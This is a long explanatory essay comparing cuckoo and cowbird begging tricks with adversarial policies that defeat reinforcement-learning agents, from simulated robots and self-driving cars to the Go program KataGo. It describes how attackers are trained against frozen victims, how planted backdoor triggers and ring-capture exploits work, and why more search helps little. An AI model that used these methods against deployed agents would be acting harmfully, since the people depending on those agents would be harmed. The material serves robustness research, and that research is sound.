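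The 2011 analysis modelled how these colours look to a bird. In the model, the patch is easier to see than the mouths of the host's own chicks, and its hue differs from theirs mainly because it reflects more ultraviolet light. Tanaka and colleagues think the patch could work as a supernormal stimulus, but testing this needs a further experiment. Painting the patch black shows that the parents respond to it, but does not show whether they respond more strongly because its colour is exaggerated.

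### Cowbirds, which share the nest

Cowbird chicks usually grow up alongside the host's own, so they also need to win a large share of the food. Dearborn (1998), in *Begging behavior and food acquisition by brown-headed cowbird nestlings*, found that cowbirds in indigo bunting nests got about twice as much food per hour as the bunting chicks.

Much of this success may come from size. An adult brown-headed cowbird weighs about three times as much as an indigo bunting. Cowbirds also tend to hatch early, and a chick can double its weight in its first day. Parents of some species prefer to feed larger chicks, or respond to begging that is easier for larger chicks.

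If size matters this much, cowbirds should do worse with bigger hosts. Dearborn and Lichtenstein report in *Begging behaviour and host exploitation in parasitic cowbirds* that cowbirds thrive with hosts that are smaller or hatch later, but fare poorly with large ones such as the rufous-bellied thrush. They conclude that cowbird chicks do not always manage to manipulate their hosts. For example, cowbirds in bunting nests sometimes flutter their wings as they beg, but the buntings appear to ignore it.

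Cowbirds may not beg unusually hard. Shiny cowbirds call louder and longer than the meadowlark chicks they grow up with, but this could be a trait of their whole family. Rivers et al. (2013) had the same hosts raise brown-headed cowbirds and red-winged blackbirds, a close relative that is not a parasite. The cowbirds begged no more intensely than the blackbirds on any of four measures, including the rate and loudness of their calls. A cowbird that outcompetes small nestmates in this way seems to succeed because it is the stronger competitor, not because it imitates a brood as a cuckoo does.

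The evidence on whether cowbirds benefit from their nestmates' begging is mixed. Live Science mentions a study in which the combined calls of a cowbird and its nestmates brought the cowbird more food than it could get alone. But in unpublished work on bunting nests that Dearborn and Lichtenstein cite, the number of bunting chicks did not affect how fast a cowbird grew, while a second cowbird in the nest slowed its growth markedly.

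### Why warbler chicks do not call like cuckoos

Since rapid calling brings so much food, it is puzzling that the hosts' own chicks do not do it too. The zoologist Arnon Lotem suggested in 1998 that they may benefit less from it than a cuckoo does. A cuckoo eats all the food its calling brings, while a chick in a brood of four has to share the food even though it bears the whole burden of its extra calling.

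For example, suppose that the extra calling costs a chick 1 unit and brings in food worth 1.5. A lone cuckoo gains

1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

A chick that gets a quarter of the food ends up with

1.5 / 4 − 1 = −0.625,

while each of its quieter siblings gains 0.375 for nothing. In general, with *n* chicks sharing equally, extra calling that costs *c* and brings in food worth *b* benefits the caller only if *b*/*n* is greater than *c*.

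This leaves out that the chicks are related. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so selection should give the siblings' gains about half the weight of the caller's own. Together the three siblings gain 1.125, and adding half of that raises the caller's total to about −0.06. A slightly larger benefit would make it positive. But parents that work harder now may raise fewer chicks later, which matters to a warbler chick and not to a cuckoo, because those later chicks would be the warbler's siblings.

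Lotem also suggested that rapid calling may increase the food that comes to the nest, while stretching up towards the parent helps a chick to get it. A chick with siblings should therefore put more of its effort into stretching. But a chick that usually wins the contest might benefit from calling like a cuckoo. In the example above, a chick that got 80% of the food would gain 1.2 and lose 1 by doing so. Lotem therefore thought that chicks in ordinary nests might sometimes exaggerate their begging too, and called for experiments to test this.

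Another possibility is that rapid calling has fewer drawbacks for a cuckoo than for a warbler chick. A cuckoo begs from a squat, and Lotem wondered whether calling is easier in that position than with an outstretched neck. Energy may not matter much, though, since Dearborn and Lichtenstein note that begging appears to use little. Predators are probably a more serious risk. When McDonald et al. (2009) broadcast sounds from nests, louder playback made the nests less likely to survive attacks by predatory birds. A warbler chick that attracts a predator endangers its siblings as well as itself, but a cuckoo has no siblings in the nest.

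Lotem's reasoning may also explain why the cuckoo imitates several chicks instead of one extremely hungry one. Beyond a certain point, extra food does a single chick little good, so selection doesn't favor parents that keep responding as it begs more intensely. Four chicks can use much more food, so selection favors parents that keep responding to cues that normally come from four.

### Calls that distract the parents

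Adult cuckoos exploit a different rule. A female spends less than ten seconds at the host's nest, removing one egg and laying her own. Her speed and secrecy help her avoid being seen, yet just after laying she often gives a loud, chuckling call. York and Davies, in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy*, proposed that the call makes the hosts react as if a hawk were nearby. A sparrowhawk threatens the parents but not their eggs, so parents that hear one should protect themselves.

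Researchers played four calls beside 24 reed warbler nests: those of a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a harmless dove. The female cuckoo's call made the warblers look around for danger about as often as the sparrowhawk's did. The male's "cuck-oo" had no more effect than the dove's call.

To see whether this helps the cuckoo, they painted one egg brown in each of 72 other nests, to stand in for a cuckoo's egg. They put a wooden cuckoo on the nest with a speaker hidden beside it, and played one of the calls for a few seconds after a parent returned. By the next day, predators had taken two of the clutches. The warblers had kept the brown egg in these numbers of the remaining nests:

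| Call | Nests where the warblers kept the egg |
|---|---|
| Female cuckoo | 13 of 17 |
| Sparrowhawk | 13 of 18 |
| Male cuckoo | 6 of 17 |
| Dove | 6 of 18 |

After three days the four groups no longer differed statistically significantly overall, but warblers that had heard a female cuckoo were still more than twice as likely to have kept the egg as those that had heard a male. The calls did not change how readily the warblers mobbed the wooden cuckoo, so the female's call seems to work by drawing attention away from the eggs rather than by making the parents too frightened to attack.

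*Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger reaction in a related species, the oriental reed warbler. The researchers played each call for two minutes to birds sitting on eggs in two parts of China. In both places, the female cuckoo's call made the birds leave their nests more often than the male's or the dove's. The researchers doubt that the birds mistook it for a hawk, because the sparrowhawk's call had a clear effect in only one of the two places and is much slower than the female cuckoo's. They think the call's speed alone alarms the birds, and mention unpublished tests in which a slowed-down version got no response.

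York and Davies found that tits, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, also became vigilant when they heard the female cuckoo's call. The reaction therefore probably doesn't depend on recognising a cuckoo, but tits might be alarmed by any rapid call. The recordings also differed between studies, since Wang, Ma and colleagues used a slower type of sparrowhawk call. So the evidence that the female cuckoo's call distracts hosts is stronger than the evidence that it does so by imitating a hawk.

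A warbler has good reason to react before it is sure, because it may die if it ignores a real hawk but usually loses only a moment if it reacts to a false alarm. Cuckoos lay in only about 5% of reed warbler nests at York and Davies's site, so that lost moment usually does no harm. Identifying the caller first would be more careful, but it would slow the bird's escape from a hawk.

### What made the feeding rule exploitable

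Another weakness of the warblers' feeding rule is that it depends on the total amount of begging in the nest, whichever chick produces it, and more of one cue can make up for less of the other. A single chick that calls fast enough can therefore get as much food as a whole brood.

Warblers could be harder to exploit if they estimated the number of chicks separately from each cue and fed only as many as the lower estimate. A brood of four makes 3.6 calls a second, or 0.9 per chick, so a cuckoo would sound like about six chicks. But if its mouth still counted as only two chicks, the warblers would bring food for two, however fast it called.

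But this rule would harm the warblers' own chicks. If one of four were hidden behind the others, the parents would hear four but see three, and would bring food for only three. Averaging the two estimates would give 3.5, which is closer to the true number. The rule would cause such mistakes in nests without cuckoos, which are the great majority. In a nest with a cuckoo, it might save the parents some work, but it wouldn't save their own young, which the cuckoo has already thrown out.

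This may help explain why the feeding rule has stayed exploitable even though many hosts have evolved defences against foreign eggs. *Cuckoo adaptations* (Davies, 2011) distinguishes the tricks that get a cuckoo past its hosts' defences from the "tuning" that fits an accepted chick to the way its hosts feed their young. Hosts evolve defences against the tricks, but they might not always evolve a response to tuning. A parasite could exploit even the stricter rule if it could fake both cues, for instance by combining a hawk-cuckoo's wing patches with a common cuckoo's calls.

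## Adversarial policies against simulated robots

In the best-known contest that Gleave and colleagues studied, the attacker controls a robot that is supposed to block a runner. The robot drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up. The runner then usually falls over too, although the two never touch and a robust runner would win easily.

The attacker makes the runner fall through what the runner perceives rather than by force, much as a cuckoo chick gets a warbler to feed it. But the runner's falls and the warbler's feeding may have different causes.

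### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

The experiments used games that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The game with the runner and blocker is called You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty and another keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete to stay standing until the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Bansal's team had trained the victims by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps and published the networks.

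Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had been trained for. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker got a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The reward did not favour odd postures, so the attacker found them by trial and error.

Over 1,000 games of You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86%, while an ordinary blocker won 47% against the same runner. The attacker was the best of five that started from different random networks. Bansal's team had published only one runner for this game, so the 86% was measured against only one victim.

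The attackers in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans a fall loses the game at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against the other two, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

### Hiding the attacker from the victim

In their masking test, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner without retraining either of them. The blocker's share of wins changed as follows:

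| | Ordinary blocker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker is worth 31 percentage points to the runner in an ordinary game and costs it 85 against the attacker. It would therefore do better blind if attackers made up more than

31 / (31 + 85) ≈ 27%

of its opponents. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner has not learned when to ignore its view of the blocker.

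Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the test in five games and added a stronger type of attacker. Gleave's attackers maximise only their own reward. In a zero-sum game that also minimises the victim's, but many games are not zero-sum. In the war game StarCraft II, for example, players can earn reward for collecting resources, which need not harm the opponent at all. Guo's attackers instead maximise

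(attacker's expected reward) − (victim's expected reward).

In StarCraft II they won 98% of games, compared with 31% for attackers trained by Gleave's method. The table shows how often the victims avoided losing when they could see each type of attacker and when they could not:

| Game | Gleave's method, seen | Gleave's method, unseen | Guo's method, seen | Guo's method, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
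| You Shall Not Pass | 48% | 97% | 26% | 98% |
| Kick and Defend | 45% | 97% | 14% | 94% |
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Sumo Ants | 91% | 95% | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 64% | 98% | 2% | 24% |

In the first two games, hiding the attacker from the victim almost completely restores the victim's performance. In Sumo Humans it helps much less, so the kneeling attacker probably doesn't win mainly through what the victim sees. Kneeling may make the attacker hard to knock over.

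The StarCraft II victim can play well without seeing its opponent, since it then wins or draws 98% of its games against the weaker attacker. But even without seeing Guo's attacker, it loses about three-quarters of their games. Much of that attacker's success must therefore come from something other than what the victim sees, such as a plan the victim handles badly or stronger play.

### Strange input or a familiar cue

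The runner loses because of what it sees. The attacker may be exploiting a simple cue, as the cuckoo does, or it may have found input so strange that the runner's policy breaks down.

Gleave and colleagues looked inside the victims' networks for evidence. At each time step they recorded the outputs of the network's two hidden layers, 128 numbers in all. They collected these for 20,000 steps of play against an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model of what was normal. The model is a weighted sum of 20 bell-shaped clusters,

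p(*x*) = *w*₁N₁(*x*) + *w*₂N₂(*x*) + … + *w*₂₀N₂₀(*x*),

where *x* is the list of 128 numbers, each N is one cluster and each *w* is its weight. A low value of p(*x*) means that the network is in a state it seldom enters in normal play.

The trained attackers produced the least likely internal states in the victim. Other ordinary opponents, which the model had not been fitted to, mostly produced states almost as likely as those from new games against the original opponent. In Sumo Humans, however, the states they produced were as unusual as those produced by an opponent that moved at random. So an unusual internal state does not by itself mean that the victim is under attack.

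This fits confusion better than imitation. If the attacker were copying something the runner knew well, the runner's network would probably stay closer to its normal states. Falling over also isn't the right response to any blocker, whereas the cuckoo's rapid call draws a response that would be right for a real brood.

However, unusual inputs alone are not enough to defeat the policy. The randomly moving opponent produced states only slightly more likely than the attacker's, yet it almost never won at You Shall Not Pass. The attacker must have found particular unusual inputs that the policy handles badly, much as a deliberate search finds the rare misclassified points on Gilmer's spheres.

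The internal states also can't rule out that a familiar cue plays some part. Like the red rod that gull chicks peck at, the contorted blocker might combine one exaggerated familiar feature with many strange ones. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the runner relied on useful but easily manipulated features, partly because a runner retrained to resist the attacker did somewhat worse against ordinary blockers. Their masking test hid all the joints at once, but hiding or restoring a few at a time could show whether a small set is responsible.

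### Attackers that cannot see their victims

Another way to learn how an attack works is to hide the victim from the attacker. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) did this in *Imitating Opponent to Win* with attackers they had trained by several methods. In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1% when it could no longer see the runner. The win rate of an attacker trained by Gleave's method fell only from 56% to 48%, and that of one trained by Guo's method only from 68% to 65%.

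These attackers can make much the same movements whatever the runner does, and it still fails. In this respect the attack resembles a cuckoo's begging, since it looks more like a display than a fight. In Sumo Humans, however, attackers produced by the same two methods did depend on responding to the victim. Their wins fell from 22% and 36% to almost nothing when they were blinded.

Bui and colleagues' own attackers use a second network, the imitator, which learns to copy the victim. A third network tries to tell the victim's actions from the copies, and the imitator improves by fooling it. The attacker then chooses its action *a* using both the current state *s* and the imitator's guess *b̂* at the victim's next action:

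α(*a* | *s*, *b̂*).

In Sumo Humans this raised the attacker's share of wins to 73%, about twice that of Guo's method. In You Shall Not Pass it made no real difference, as one would expect if the attacker there doesn't need to know what the runner will do next. (The blinded version still won 69% of its sumo games, but it was not fully blind, since it continued to receive the imitator's guesses.)

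The new attackers also produced different activations in the victims' networks than earlier attackers did. A single victim can therefore have several weaknesses, and a search that finds one may miss the others.

### Fewer joints, and a loophole

Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be easier to attack when the attacker controlled more of what the victims observed. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe and an Ant's take 15, so a humanoid attacker controls more of what its victim observes. As predicted, the attackers did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans.

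But the two bodies differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is probably harder to topple, and a game of Sumo Ants is a draw if either robot falls from the arena before touching the other. Guo's attackers learned to jump off on purpose, so neither they nor the victims won often. This strategy exploits the game's rules rather than the victim's policy, which explains why hiding the attacker made almost no difference.

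The two methods' rewards explain why only one of them found this trick. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw −1 to both players. An attacker that maximises its own reward gets −1 whether it loses or draws, so it has no reason to prefer a draw. An attacker that maximises the difference gets

−1 − 1 = −2 for a loss

−1 − (−1) = 0 for a draw,

so it gains a lot by jumping off the arena when it can't win.

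Attacks can also work on policies with small observations. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes three robot policies with low-dimensional observations, each facing attackers that played a simulated human. Every robot did significantly worse against at least one of the attackers trained on it, and average reward fell by as much as 126% (rewards could be negative). More joints may make an attack easier to find, but the Ant result doesn't show that policies with small observations are safe.

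### Prey and bystanders

Later researchers gave attackers less information or a less direct role. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied chases in which the victims were a team of slow predators and the attackers controlled faster prey. The prey often could not see all the predators, so they learned a separate policy for each number in view, from none to three when there were three predators. Rare situations provided little to learn from, so the method also shared experience between similar ones.

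The predators' average score, which combined catches and collisions, fell to between 52% and 59% of normal, depending on what limited the prey's view. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators at all.

This is weak evidence that the prey exploited a cue. They mostly fled to the edges of the map at top speed and dodged whatever came near, which is a sensible way to escape any slower predator. The "normal" figure also came from easy prey that kept moving at a fixed speed and direction until they hit something. But these prey nearly always did better than prey trained by self-play, so they probably learned something about these particular predators' weaknesses by practising against them.

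Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further and attacked with bystanders. In their StarCraft II battles, the victims fight an army controlled by the game, while the bystanders belong to neither side and do not harm the victims directly. The bystanders moved at random while the victims were training. The researchers then froze the victims' policies and trained the bystanders to make the victims fail, rewarding them when the victims took damage or were delayed in their task.

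The bystanders had a large effect:

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Success rates like these don't show whether one car confused the other's policy or merely obstructed the other car. A car can ruin another's journey by getting in its way, even if the other car has an excellent policy. Repeating the masking test would help distinguish the two, though a driver that can't see nearby cars would also crash more often because it can't avoid them.

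### Better searches, and attacks in traffic

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) improved the search for weaknesses by having the language model GPT-4o write reward functions for the attacker. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four functions, the researchers trained an attacker on each, and GPT-4o used the results of the best one to write the next four. After four rounds, the researchers trained the attacker further to exploit the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most.

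To check that such moments exist, they forced the runner in You Shall Not Pass to act at random for a few steps. The runner failed in 52% of games when they left it alone, 57% when they picked the steps at random, and 79% when they used the steps their method had picked.

The finished attackers succeeded in 85% of games of You Shall Not Pass, compared with 51% for Gleave's method. In three highway driving tasks, they succeeded in 54% to 60% of attempts, compared with 27% to 33%. Part of the gain may come from better play rather than better exploitation. The reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo included points for standing upright and controlling the ring, which would help against almost any opponent. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes another method, IMAP, which gives attackers an internal reward for seeking states that expose weaknesses.

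Researchers now use similar attacks to test self-driving software in simulated traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) compares several driving policies under attack by other vehicles. Two policies each failed in 51% of scenarios but had different kinds of collisions. A third failed in only 26% but was brittle at high speed. Reckless driving alone would probably have caused crashes that were more alike, so these differences suggest that the attacking vehicles adapted to each policy's weaknesses.

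A crash can also be unavoidable, so failures without one are more informative. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), attacking vehicles sometimes made the victim stall at an intersection or leave its planned path without a collision. The attackers tended to move in ways that a model of normal traffic rated as unlikely. As with the contorted blocker, the victims may have failed because this behavior was unusual, though a car may also have good reason to stop when another behaves oddly.

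### Attacks with an identifiable cue

A few experiments show much more clearly what the victim responds to. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies agents that have to work together. An attacker in such a task can always ruin the result by refusing to do its part, so the researchers designed a method that avoids this sabotage. One victim trained by self-play relied on the two agents moving around each other clockwise, and the attacker exploited this. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the attacker.

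The clockwise rule is a good example of a shortcut. It presumably worked throughout training because the victim's partners followed it too, but the task doesn't depend on which way the agents turn. The attacker exploits the rule by breaking it, unlike the cuckoo, which supplies the cue its hosts respond to.

Experimenters can also plant a cue deliberately, creating a backdoor. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a defence against such backdoors in You Shall Not Pass, sumo and other games. When the victim sees the opponent make a particular set of movements, it switches to a policy designed to fail. The researchers chose the movements at random, so a trigger does not have to resemble anything the victim already knows. The cue is known in this case because someone built the response to it, whereas nobody planted the runner's weakness, and its exact trigger remains unknown.

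Most of these attacks only make the victim fail, whereas a cuckoo needs its hosts to keep working. The attack in *Beyond Crash* (2026) is closer to the cuckoo's, because the victim, a self-driving car, has to keep driving well enough to reach a destination the attacker chose. The attacker's vehicle drives in front and displays images designed to influence the victim's steering, changing them as the two cars move. In simulation, the attack led the victim to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes, and it also worked on a physical test platform. It is not an adversarial policy in the strict sense, because displaying such images goes beyond ordinary driving.

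## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The simulated runners and wrestlers move less well than people do, so they might have been exploitable only because they needed more training. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues attacked it partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, yet it lost nearly every game to an attacker that a novice can beat.

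### Capture, life and scoring

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive. A group is dead if it can't avoid capture, and players seldom spend moves capturing one because it can't escape.

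A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. People then usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a rule that suits computers better. Each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in areas that border only their stones. An uncaptured dead stone therefore prevents the opponent from scoring the empty points around it, unless the opponent's surrounding stones would be safe even if the opponent passed at every turn.

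### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + α · P · √N / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average estimate for the positions already examined after that move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves at that point, and *α* is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability from the network but that the search has seldom tried. KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

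The number of positions KataGo examines before each move is called its visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts its network to predict the moves its search chose and the winner of each game, so the network gradually learns what the search finds.

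### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues built their attacker from KataGo's training code but gave it a much smaller network, which needs about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

They also changed the attacker's search so that, at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, it draws a move from KataGo's own network. In self-play, a program's search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own, which makes it bad at finding traps. Suppose that a move wins if the opponent gives the wrong reply and loses if the opponent gives the right one. A search that always gives the opponent the right reply values the move at 0, and will choose an alternative that wins 20% of the time. But if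 KataGo's network gives the wrong reply a probability of 90%, a search that draws replies from that network values the move at 0.9.

The simpler version of the attacker's search treats KataGo as if it played without search, which underestimates KataGo's strength. The researchers also tried a version that simulates KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns. That version found some winning moves that the simpler one missed, but it multiplies the computation needed for the attacker's search by the number of visits it simulates.

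The attacker's network started from random weights because the researchers had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, and because a random start made it more likely to find something other than ordinary good play. But a random player loses every game to KataGo, so it gets little guidance from the results. KataGo's training code helps because it also trains the network to predict details that can be learned from a lost game, such as who will own each point on the board.

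The attacker also began with easier victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the researchers started with an early one and moved to a later one once the attacker was winning more than half its games. For the second of their two exploits, they trained the attacker against 11 networks playing without search, then gave the last network search and raised its visits in stages from 2 to 131,072.

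### Passing too early

The first attack was on KataGo playing without search. The attacker won 99.9% of games, and training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo by securing one corner and leaving KataGo most of the board, apart from some scattered stones that people would consider dead. KataGo then passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. The attacker's corner counts in full, while its scattered stones stop much of KataGo's area from counting.

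In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo lost under the scoring rule used in the attack, although two people would have removed the scattered stones and declared it the winner. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss counts because KataGo had trained under that rule, its network receives the rules as part of its input, and they had turned off its optional features for more human-like passing. KataGo therefore did fail at the game it was playing. But the exploit provides little evidence about whether it can judge which stones are alive, which is what people usually mean by being good at Go.

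It is also unclear which cue KataGo responded to. It may have treated isolated enemy stones as dead and ignored them, which would be a good rule in most positions. Wang and colleagues suggest only that these games looked very different from self-play. A little search was enough to stop the attack, which won about 15% of games when KataGo had 8 visits and failed when it had 32.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own safe territory. The attacker lost every game against this version. But the patch created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that can't pass may have to move first. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

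### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues next trained an attacker from scratch against the patched KataGo. This took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, largely because the later victims used so much search. The attacker learned a different exploit, the cyclic attack, in which it captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

One game shows how this happens. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. Around move 20, the attacker started a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring.

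From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved its stones at any time in the next hundred moves or so, and the researchers think that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a way. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, because it lacked the two eyes it needed to survive and the attacker could fill its remaining liberties.

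KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimate can stay high for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

Even when KataGo wins, it may not have detected the threat. The team's Go expert examined ten games that the attacker lost, and in all of them KataGo had formed a ring or was one stone short of one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring but did not, sometimes because it had not predicted that KataGo would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that a player far ahead might have made anyway.

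The attacker is a poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and when the researchers let the public play against it online for a month, it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It chose its moves as if its online opponents were KataGo, which may have weakened its play somewhat, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much. The results are non-transitive, since KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo.

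Partway through training, the attacker began to win more often against KataGo's later networks but less often against a very early and much weaker one. The team's expert suspected that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its stones, even though it was no better at detecting the trap. The stronger networks had learned to skip those moves and gain points elsewhere, which works better against almost any opponent except this attacker.

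### What more search does

Search makes the cyclic attack less successful, but only gradually. These are the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

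More search helps so little because KataGo's network also evaluates the positions the search reaches. If the network treats the ring as safe, it will do the same in nearly all the continuations, so a move that rescues the ring will score no better than many others. The search corrects this error only when it follows a line far enough for the danger to become obvious.

The work of reading ahead grows quickly with the number of moves. If three moves were worth considering at every turn, there would be 3⁶ = 729 ways to play the next six moves and 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to play the next eight. KataGo's search is selective and does not try them all, but a trap that takes two more moves to spring is still much harder to find.

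The researchers tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, each at KataGo's last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in five positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

However, the attacker can respond by setting deeper traps. The shortest route from KataGo's decisive mistake to the capture averaged 6.4 moves in games where KataGo used less search and 8.4 moves in games where it used ten million visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it failed in all five.

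The attacker doesn't benefit from more search in the same way, since its results stopped improving at around 600 visits and may have got slightly worse beyond that. Its advantage seems to come from exploiting KataGo's evaluation errors, not from calculating further ahead.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. The network he was discussing is convolutional, so in each layer, every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers.

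Take three stones in a row, with 1, 2 and 1 liberties. The middle stone hears of one liberty from the left and one from the right, and adds its own two:

1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

This works for any group that branches without closing on itself, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the counts can keep going round. Suppose that a ring of 20 stones has 3 liberties, and that the counts move one stone per layer. After 40 layers, the clockwise count has gone round twice and reached 6, and so has the anticlockwise count. A stone with no liberties of its own would add these to get

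6 + 6 = 12.

The group now seems to have 12 liberties, though three well-placed stones could capture it.

A correct rule would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and would probably be harder to learn. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simple rule would leave very few errors for training to correct. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common and cause no trouble.

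If this is right, the exploit depends on a simple cue, much as the cuckoo's does. The apparent number of liberties is normally a good guide to a group's safety, but a ring inflates it, as rapid calling inflates the apparent number of chicks in a nest. Unlike the cuckoo, the attacker can't produce the misleading cue by itself. It has to offer KataGo a small group to surround, so that KataGo builds the ring out of its own stones.

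When Wu edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer joined into a ring but the group inside remained trapped, KataGo consistently stopped misjudging them. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but weaker evidence that the network is miscounting liberties in particular. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo's network already receives liberty counts as part of its input, so it may be overestimating something related, such as how long a group could hold out. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but allowed that its details could be wrong.

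To look for the effect inside the network, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the ring but altered the score by at most a point and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

Each of the 256 channels in layer 26 is a map of the whole board, and two or three of them also showed clearly different activity between the two positions. The same channels differed between ordinary KataGo and a version that had trained on rings. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

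This comparison is much closer than the robot experiments to the test that played cuckoo calls beside a nest, because it changes the suspected cue and almost nothing else. But the researchers compared only a few pairs of positions and did not alter the channels directly to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change. Larger differences between the ordinary and retrained networks also began several layers earlier, so the channels may reflect the mistake without causing it.

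A program built on a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, was also vulnerable, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole cause. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore suspect self-play, which may give a program little incentive to explore rings of stones.

Other evidence suggests that a network's design and training both matter. Yan-Ru Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played Wang and colleagues' attacker from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games, and the mixed network lost 24%. The mixed network was also much better at judging who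 owned the stones in the ring.

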